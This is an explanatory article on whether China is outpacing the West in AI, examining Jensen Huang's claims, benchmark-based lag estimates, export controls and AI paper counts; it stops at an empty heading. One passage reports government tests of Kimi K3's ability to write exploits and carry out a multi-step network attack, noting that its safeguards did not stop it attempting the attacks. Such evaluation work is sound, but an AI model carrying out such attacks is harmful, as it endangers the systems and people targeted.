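# The pace of AI development in China and the West, and whether regulation or culture slows the West

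## What is being compared, and what is claimed

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the programs behind products such as chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers compare the two countries' pace by testing the models, counting papers and engineers, adding up computing power, and measuring how many people and firms use AI in ordinary work. The comparison has become political because some executives and officials argue that China is overtaking the West, that Western rules and distrust of the technology are to blame, and that governments should therefore regulate less. "The West" here means the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, which differ a good deal in their rules and in what they build.

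Jensen Huang, who ran the American chipmaker Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, told the Financial Times on the sidelines of its London conference on 5 November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race". Axios (2025), in *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*, reported his complaint that US states were considering rules that could add up to "50 new regulations", while Beijing subsidised energy to get local companies to run Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips. He also said that "cynicism" about AI was holding back Western countries, including the United States and Britain, according to TRT World's *Nvidia CEO says China will 'win the AI race'* (2025). Starrs and Slabaugh (2025), in *Will China win the AI race?*, mention two more of his reasons, China's research talent and the risk that the US ban on selling it the best chips would spur Beijing to catch up. Nicolas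 Chaillan, a former software chief of the US Air Force, had made part of this argument in 2021, when he blamed American slowness on ethical debates at home.

Huang softened his prediction within hours, saying in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI". A week earlier, at an Nvidia conference in Washington, he had said "we are well ahead today". By July 2026, when a strong new Chinese model had alarmed investors, he saw "zero possibility" of China running US companies off the road and rejected the idea of "a race with an endpoint", as Axios reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). It is hard to tell what his original prediction meant if the race has no endpoint and therefore no winner.

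He also had money at stake. The US government barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips in China, a market that Huang valued at $50 billion, and he had lobbied repeatedly against the ban. Nolan (2025), in *Is China about to win the AI race?*, acknowledged that Huang might have a vested interest but took the claim seriously. Nolan's answer to whether China had already won was "Probably not just yet". Huang could still be right, but his word alone is not much evidence.

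### Four claims in one

The argument has four parts:

1. China is advancing faster than the West.
2. Western rules slow the West.
3. Western attitudes slow the West.
4. Western governments should therefore loosen their oversight of AI.

Huang more or less stated the first three and implied the last, though Axios interpreted his remarks as frustration with calls for regulation.

To find out whether China is advancing faster, researchers have to measure Chinese and Western models repeatedly rather than rank them once. To test the claim that regulation slows the West, they have to compare developers bound by a rule with similar developers who are not. The effect of attitudes is harder to study. A survey can show that people in one country distrust AI more than people in another, but researchers still have to link that distrust to a cancelled project, a lost customer or an engineer who took a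 different job. Whether to loosen oversight is partly a question of values, and the answer depends on both the harms the rules prevent and the burdens they impose.

Any of these claims can be true while the next one is false. China could be advancing faster simply because it has more electricity and builds more quickly. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO warns 'China is going to win the AI race'* (2025) reports that Huang listed both cheaper energy and fewer regulatory hurdles among China's advantages. A month after the London remarks, he complained about slow construction, saying that in China "they can build a hospital in a weekend", as Paoli reported in *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct* (2025). Rules may cause some of that delay, but they are rules about land, building and power lines, so repealing an AI safety law would not connect a data centre to the grid any sooner.

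If AI rules do slow Western developers, public attitudes may still play no part, since a reporting duty can delay a release even in a country whose public is delighted with AI. If distrust holds the West back, because hospitals and banks will not buy systems they do not trust, loosening oversight could be the wrong remedy. People who already distrust AI may distrust it more once nobody checks it. Proof that rules slow development would also not settle whether to loosen them; most people want to keep drug trials, for example, even though trials slow down medicine.

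The claim about rules does not depend on the claim about China, either. American rules could be slowing American developers even if those developers are increasing their lead over their Chinese rivals.

### Level, rate and lead

People often confuse three quantities. The level is how capable a country's best model is on a given date. The rate is how much that level rises per month or year. The lead is the time between one country reaching a level and the other reaching it, which is called the capability lag when describing the country that is behind.

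Take two imaginary countries whose best models both gain one point a month on some test:

| Date | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| January | 150 | 143 |
| August | 157 | 150 |
| The next January | 162 | 155 |

Country B reaches 150 in August, seven months after Country A, so it lags by seven months. Both countries gain 12 points a year, so if nothing changes, A will stay ahead even though it isn't improving faster than B.

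If B gained one and a half points a month instead, it would stand at 161 after a year, one point behind, and would draw level after 14 months. Until then B would be behind but improving faster. So Huang could say without contradiction that China was slightly behind and that it would win, because the first remark was about the lead and the second was a forecast based on rates. "Well ahead" and "nanoseconds behind" are harder to reconcile, because both describe the American lead and he said them a week apart. I doubt any measurement moved that far in a week.

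Whether the gap is narrowing can also depend on whether it is measured in points or months. If both countries doubled their pace to two points a month, B would still trail A by seven points, but its lag would fall from seven months to three and a half.

DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described China as having gone from up to five years behind to just a few months. If that is roughly right, Chinese models improved faster on average over the period. They will not necessarily overtake American models, because following a known route is usually easier than finding a new one. Models also improve in jumps with each release, so the rankings on any given day depend heavily on who released last. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September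 it ranked ninth, as ABC News reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It fell because American companies had released new models.

### Slower than what?

Saying that a rule "slowed" a country means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. Suppose Country A gains 12 points a year under its AI rules and would have gained 13 without them. The rules slowed it by one point a year, even if Country B gains only 10. If A would have gained 12 points anyway, the rules didn't slow it, even if B gains 18. Comparing A's gains with B's therefore doesn't show whether the rules slowed A.

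This is why China is a poor substitute for "the West without regulation". It differs from the West in its access to chips, its electricity supply and the state's role in its economy, and it has AI rules of its own. Researchers look for closer substitutes, such as similar firms that a rule happens not to cover, or the same firms before the rule existed. Each substitute is imperfect, so much of judging a study is working out how far its substitute differs from the unregulated case.

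Anyone who claims that a rule slows development also needs to specify whether the alternative is no rule or a different one. In the case of Huang's complaint about 50 new regulations, the realistic alternative to a patchwork of state laws could, for an American developer, be a single federal law. Comparing the state laws with a federal law may give a different estimate of how much regulation slows development than comparing them with no law.

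### Models, developers and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and models soon lose that status. In July 2026 the two models ranked above Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index were Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Both companies are in San Francisco. The other main American developers are Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI, maker of the GLM models) and Alibaba, maker of the Qwen models; MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi also build large models. Europe has Mistral AI in Paris, and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, but the companies competing to build the most capable models are mostly American and Chinese. European rules therefore affect frontier development largely through American firms that sell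 in Europe.

Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, defines these as models whose trained numerical parameters, the weights, are publicly available, so users can run them on their own machines and often adjust them. The developer may still keep the training data and source code private. Some open-weight models also need more hardware than many users have. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), for example, recommends systems with 64 or more specialised chips. The leading American models are mostly closed, and customers reach them only through the developer's own service or a partner's.

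Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is roughly the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. For instance, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second will perform about 3 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. A developer with slower chips can reach the same total by using more of them or training for longer. Running a finished model for customers also takes computing power. Taboga reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after the launch of Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity.

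Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. AI developers everywhere do some of it, but Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese companies of going much further, by sending American models huge numbers of queries to collect their reasoning. In April 2026 the White House described the practice as "industrial scale". Beijing calls the accusations baseless. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that talent, infrastructure and resources explained a great deal of Kimi's success, though she also compared distillation to teaching students to pass tests. If Chinese models improve partly by learning from American ones, their pace depends on the American pace and could slow as they catch up.

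Export controls are US rules that limit China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power. They restrict what American firms may supply to China, whereas AI safety laws govern what developers do at home. Huang objected to both, but someone else could want strict controls on chip exports and light regulation of American AI developers, or the reverse. How far the controls have slowed China depends on how it would have progressed without them, which no one can observe. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that they had forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient".

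### A short timeline

- July 2017: China's State Council, the national cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. In the translation that DigiChina published as *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), the council wanted China to keep pace with advanced countries by 2020 and to lead in some technologies by 2025. It admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and high-end chips. It also planned for AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessments by 2025, so regulation was part of the Chinese programme from early on.

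- October 2022: The US Commerce Department imposed its first broad controls on chips for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out licence requirements for certain advanced chips, for chipmaking equipment, and for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. Officials gave military uses and human rights abuses as their reasons, and one of them cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030.

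- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning. Taboga puts its price at $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, against $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek's reported training costs were also startlingly low: about $5.6 million for the base model, without earlier research and trial runs, plus $294,000 for a later stage. Stanford's AI Index had estimated $79 million for GPT-4. DeepSeek supplied most of its own figures, and later analyses questioned them. Investors reacted late: the model came out on 20 January, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after adoption data and outside analyses had circulated. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in those days.

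- July 2026: Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, as Lv reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). Moonshot itself conceded that the model "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Graylin told DW that Chinese companies were pricing comparable models at a tenth of the American level, which does not fit Kimi K3. By Taboga's figures, running a standard set of tests on it cost 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% less than on Claude Fable 5. That is cheaper, but nothing like the price gap that DeepSeek had opened.

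- November 2026: The US government moved against Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

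## Tests of models: how many months apart

Researchers measure how far one country's best models lag behind another's by giving the models the same tests and finding when the leader first reached the follower's current score. Most of the tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. Estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from about six weeks to about eight months. Researchers choose different problems and define the lag differently.

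### From scores to months

No single benchmark can track progress for long. Once every new model scores above 95%, the benchmark can't distinguish between them, and most models from 2023 would have scored near zero on one that is hard enough for today's models. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using item response theory, a method from educational testing. When students have taken different exams of unknown difficulty, the method estimates the students' ability and the exams' difficulty together from all the results.

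*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), explains how this works for AI. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Epoch chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores it has, so a model doesn't need to have taken every benchmark. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

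To turn scores into a lag, Epoch AI works day by day:

1. It takes the best Chinese model available on that day.
2. It finds the last date on which the leading US model was no better. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.
3. The time since that date is the lag for that day.
4. It repeats this for every day in the period and averages the results.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, came out on 6 November 2025 and scored 146.1 on the scale Epoch AI used in September 2026. OpenAI's o3, the US leader from 16 April 2025, scored 147.1, which counts as equal because it is within one point. OpenAI released o3-pro on 10 June, and its score of 147.5 was just outside that tolerance. 9 June was therefore the last day on which the US leader counted as no better than Kimi K2 Thinking, which was five months behind when it came out. Without the one-point tolerance, the date would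 be 15 April and the lag almost seven months.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the start of 2026, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. Every model that led the index in those years was American, although Epoch lists Google DeepMind's models as both American and British. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

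The early figures depend heavily on small differences in score, because the American frontier hardly moved for a year after GPT-4. GPT-4 scores 126.2, and Claude 3 Opus, which overtook it in February 2024, scores 126.5. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B reached 125.3 in June 2024. It was 15 months behind without the tolerance and three months behind with it. Each score's uncertainty is several points wide, so I wouldn't rely much on the 14-month maximum.

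Europe is much further back than China. Mistral's highest-scoring model in Epoch's data, Mistral Medium 3.5, was released in April 2026 and scored 142.5. OpenAI had passed that level 16 months earlier and Alibaba nine months earlier. Claims that China is catching up with "the West" in frontier models are therefore about the United States.

### Eight points, but four months

Epoch also measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through an online service, and Amazon publishes the weights of its model Ergo.

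Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and at four months, with an average gap of eight ECI points, for 1 January to 28 May 2026. In October 2026, Epoch reported a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity alone (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

The four months and the eight points seem inconsistent. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points should take about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

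Most of the difference comes from a generous definition of catching up. Epoch randomly redraws its benchmark results many times, with some results appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates every model's score each time. An open-weight model counts as level with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these redraws. If Epoch required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

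The remaining month or so arises because the frontier moves in jumps, while the figure of 14 points a year assumes steady progress. On 1 May 2026, for example, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 and the best closed model was GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4. At the trend rate, that gap equals six and a half months. But the first closed model to pass 151.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, released five and a half months earlier, on 18 November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, and GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December, scored 154.2. If Kimi K2.6 counts as level with both under the 5% rule, the next closed model to beat it came out on 5 February 2026, and the lag drops below three months.

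The 5% rule makes the lag look shorter when the data are noisy, because the follower qualifies as level more easily when Epoch's estimates of the scores are less precise. Six months is the better estimate of the lag, and four months is closer to a lower bound.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests and uses a simpler version of item response theory. It calculates the probability p that a model will solve a task as

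p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model solves the task half the time. Unlike Epoch's formula, this one has no slope, so every task responds to capability in the same way. CAISI then stretches the capabilities onto a scale where 200 points triple the odds of success, the odds being the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

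In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects, weighting each subject equally. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, both plus or minus 28 points. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

Each 200 points on the scale triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead makes its odds about 12.5 times V4 Pro's (3^2.3). If GPT-5.5 solves a certain task 90% of the time, its odds are nine to one. V4 Pro's odds are then 9 ÷ 12.5, or 0.72 to one, which is a success rate of 0.72 ÷ 1.72, or about 42%. CAISI has also described the scale as a tenfold change in odds for every 400 points, which gives 39%.

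The gap's apparent size depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. V4 Pro should solve about 7% of tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, but almost 90% of tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time. A benchmark full of easy problems will therefore make the two models look similar.

CAISI's results also varied widely across subjects. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, scoring 96% or 97% against 96% to 100%. It was far behind on a set of hacking challenges (32% against 71%), on translating software from one programming language to another (44% against 78%) and on abstract visual puzzles (46% against 79%). The 800 points average over these differences.

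DeepSeek's own report implies a lag of two months rather than eight, because DeepSeek chose different benchmarks. On those, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

Readers have good reason to be wary of CAISI's choice. Outsiders can't see the questions in a private test, so they can't check whether the questions are fair or the marking is correct. CAISI built the software-translation test itself and hadn't yet published a detailed description of it. CAISI also works for a government that wants American companies to win. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

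However, keeping a test private prevents developers from training their models on its questions. CAISI also says that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, rather than picking them for their results. The set could still have favoured American strengths from the start, and cybersecurity, where V4 Pro did badly, counts for a fifth of the score.

I trust CAISI's eight-month figure more than Lutnick's remarks would suggest, partly because CAISI also reported results that favoured DeepSeek, finding that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. More importantly, Epoch, which isn't part of the government, reached nearly the same answer. It scores V4 Pro at 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150, which puts V4 Pro eight and a half months behind at release if no tolerance applies.

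### Gaps in per cent

Other widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at 2.7%, based on scores of 1503 for the best US model and 1464 for the best Chinese one. The scores come from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) took the AI Index to suggest that China had largely erased the US advantage. In the same month David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months.

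The 2.7% comes from dividing 1503 by 1464. That ratio is meaningless because Arena's scale has an arbitrary zero, like the Celsius scale. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8.4%, without changing any prediction about which model would beat which.

The 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the American model's answer to the Chinese model's about 56% of the time. On this scale, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so the stronger model's chance of winning a vote is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)). The lead is small, but it measures popularity, and voters who ask everyday questions may never ask anything hard enough to reveal a difference in ability.

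Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial data company, also measures the gap as a percentage. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026, and fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% by October. Percentages like these are hard to convert into months. If they compare scores out of 100, the gap will shrink whenever both countries' models approach full marks, even if the difference in capability stays the same.

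China Daily also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who thought China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and only two to three months behind since. The longest lag Epoch found is 14 months, so Zhang's estimate of the earlier gap looks too long. His estimate of the present gap is shorter than most.

### Did Kimi K3 catch up?

The strongest claims for China followed the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of building web pages, and finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that K3 had overturned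 the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Analysts cited in Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought the gap could narrow to "weeks".

Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. These results look impressive for a company that was supposedly half a year behind, but 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. None tested cybersecurity, biology or very long documents, and few tested hard mathematics.

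To see how much the choice of tests mattered, scaling01 calculated K3's lag on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agentic work and short programming problems, K3 was about a month and a half behind. Epoch had not yet given K3 an ECI score, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary one of 155.5 from the available benchmark results, which put K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. Epoch later scored K3 at 157.3, a level OpenAI had passed with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, which makes the lag 4.4 months. K3 was also 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, a gap that takes the same 4.4 months to close at 14 points a year.

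All of these lags are backward-looking: they measure how long ago the American frontier was where China's is now. A forward-looking lag forecasts how long China will take to reach today's American level. By extending the Chinese trend, scaling01 predicted that in March 2027 China would match Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. That would be 11 months after the model's launch, much longer than the backward-looking lag, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. The forecast deserves less confidence because it assumes that Chinese progress continues in a straight line.

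The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested K3's hacking skills a week after the model came out. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test in which models had to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

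The agencies also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It also clearly beat GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for hacking, which reached step 11 on average.

The usual objection to private tests applies less here because Carnegie Mellon University developed the browser test and made it public. The agencies switched off the American models' safety filters to measure their full ability, so the comparison doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get those models to do. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The agencies called their results preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score is based on the browser test alone.

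Fedasiuk's claim is right for some kinds of programming. K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is useful for AI research. The claim is wrong for hacking, and for hard mathematics, where K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. On balance, China was still behind, but by less than before.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag vary by about six months. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put it about two months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, gives a lag of 2.2 months, based on the model being level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI estimated eight months, and Epoch's scores imply eight and a half.

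The estimated gap depends partly on whether the tests are public or private. The analysis *How far behind are open models* covered eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. Open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on the private tests and four to six months behind on the public ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, either by training on similar problems or by choosing whichever version scores best. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers plausibly do this more aggressively. Distillation may also help more with familiar problems than with new ones. But the difference doesn't prove tuning, because the private tests may cover harder subjects.

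Tests also go out of date, so a model that has caught up on the tests of 2024 may be well behind on the tasks of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore divides the history of these models into eras and judges each by the benchmarks that mattered then.

Published scores also leave out models that only their developers can test. Epoch AI warns that the leading closed developers don't always release their best models, for safety or commercial reasons, so its estimates may understate the gap. Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 under a restricted programme called Project Glasswing, but staff had been using some version of it since 24 February. scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161, compared with 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro, then the highest on Epoch's list.

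Unreleased models affect a forward-looking lag more than a backward-looking one. Anthropic's staff first had access to Mythos Preview, which was far above K3's level, on 24 February. OpenAI passed K3's level on 5 March, so counting from the earlier date would add only nine days to K3's lag. The lag would grow by more if other American companies privately had models stronger than K3 before 24 February. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, so the size of the correction is unknown.

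Delays before release also distort the comparison. scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough safety testing adds about a month to the true gap. If regulation holds back a finished American model for two months, China will appear to catch up even though nobody's research has slowed. Axios reported, for instance, that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

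Finally, some researchers measure the lag only on the day a model comes out, while Epoch's averages include the days between releases. The lag is shortest on release day and then grows by a day every day until the country releases a better model. K3 was 4.4 months behind on 16 July. By 1 September no Chinese model in Epoch's data had beaten it, so the lag had grown to almost six months. Estimates of the lag published in the week of a big Chinese release will therefore nearly always be small.

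### Shrinking, stable or growing?

Comparing the release dates of both countries' models removes that problem. The table uses Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026 and lists every Chinese model since the start of 2025 that beat the previous Chinese record by more than one point. The last column shows how long before each model's release an American model first passed the same score, without any tolerance.

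| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First US model above it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 142.0 | o1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 and o4-mini | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 and o4-mini | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.4 | GPT-5 | 7.8 |
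| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

Some of these lags are shorter than the four-month minimum Epoch published at the start of 2026. Epoch has since revised its scores, and it may have counted from the release of the American model that the Chinese one matched, which would give longer lags.

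R1 stands out because in January 2025 only one American model on the list was ahead of it, and that model was five weeks old. After R1, the lag moved between about three and eight months without a clear direction. The last three values are lower than the two before them, but with nine releases and scores that are uncertain by a couple of points each way, it's too early to tell whether this is the start of a trend or luck.

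Other measures differ on whether the lag has shrunk. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the open-weight lag fell from a peak of almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in 2026. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four. The lag seems to have shrunk on the public tests of everyday usefulness and to have held steady or grown on harder and more private ones.

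The newest figures leave the size of the gap unclear. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). American companies then released stronger models, and by 4 December K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days, or about three months, behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. Raschka measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved, so the 93 days will not grow before Moonshot releases a successor.

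On Epoch's scale, at least, China has been keeping pace with the United States from a few months behind. Between the updated R1 in May 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, the best Chinese score rose 13.5 points a year, almost the same as the American frontier's 14. Measured from the original R1 in January 2025, the Chinese rate was only about 12. Huang's prediction that China would win is therefore justified only if there is some reason to expect Chinese developers to speed up or American ones to slow down.

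## Counts of papers, patents and researchers

Counts of papers and researchers might show a change of pace before model tests do. If China is training more AI researchers and publishing more of the ideas behind future models, its developers could speed up later, as Huang's prediction requires. China leads most of the counts, some by a wide margin. But the European Union, which is far behind the frontier, also publishes slightly more AI papers than the United States.

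### How to count a paper

Comparisons of countries by their AI papers depend on which database researchers use, which papers they count as being about AI, and how they credit each paper to the countries where its authors work.

Counts of AI papers can differ several-fold depending on how AI is defined. For 2024, the research technology company Digital Science counted about 60,000, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) counted 258,000 in its *AI Index Report 2026*, using software that sorts papers into computer science topics by their titles and abstracts.

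Country totals also depend on how papers with authors in several countries are counted. Whole counting gives full credit to every country with at least one author, while fractional counting divides a single credit among the countries. Suppose Country A's researchers write five papers on their own, and Country B's write two on their own and four with colleagues in Country C. Each joint paper has one author from B and three from C. Country B then leads A by six to five under whole counting but trails by three to five when credit is split by author.

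| Country | Whole count | Fractional count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3 |

B ranks first under whole counting. Under fractional counting, B gets two credits for its own papers and a quarter of a credit for each of its four joint papers, three in total, so A is well ahead. If the joint papers are also the most cited, B has a share in all of the top four and A has none of them.

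Older papers have also had longer to collect citations, so researchers either count citations over a fixed number of years or divide each paper's total by its age. They then compare countries' average citations or their shares of the most-cited papers.

### A third of the world's papers

Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used fractional counting and OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly publications. A paper counted as AI if OpenAlex had tagged it "AI" or "machine learning". Papers on language processing or computer vision counted only if they had one of those tags too. These are the percentages of the world's AI papers:

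| | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.90 | 28.66 | 17.02 | 20.63 | 35.91 |
| United States | 27.56 | 14.94 | 15.61 | 18.48 | 12.01 |
| European Union | 29.53 | 23.01 | 23.22 | 17.26 | 12.40 |
| United Kingdom | 8.03 | 3.93 | 4.32 | 4.09 | 2.74 |

In 2025 mainland China published three times as many AI papers as the United States, and about a third more than the United States, the EU and the UK combined. The 2025 figures are provisional, and OpenAlex lists author affiliations for only about half of AI papers.

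A share can fall without output falling, because shares add up to 100%. Rapid growth in China and India (from 1% to 10%) therefore pushes down everyone else's share. The timing also doesn't fit a simple explanation based on AI regulation. More than half of the EU's decline since 2015 had happened by 2020, before the European Commission proposed its AI Act, and the American share rose slightly in 2025, from about 11.2% to 12%.

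Stanford HAI also used OpenAlex, but it put China's share of AI papers in 2024 at only 17.8%, compared with Hung's 33.1%. Most of the difference comes from papers whose authors' country is unknown. These make up 39% of Stanford HAI's total, and Hung left them out. Without them, China's share in the Stanford data would be 29%. Different definitions of AI and different treatment of joint papers probably explain the rest.

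### The most-cited work

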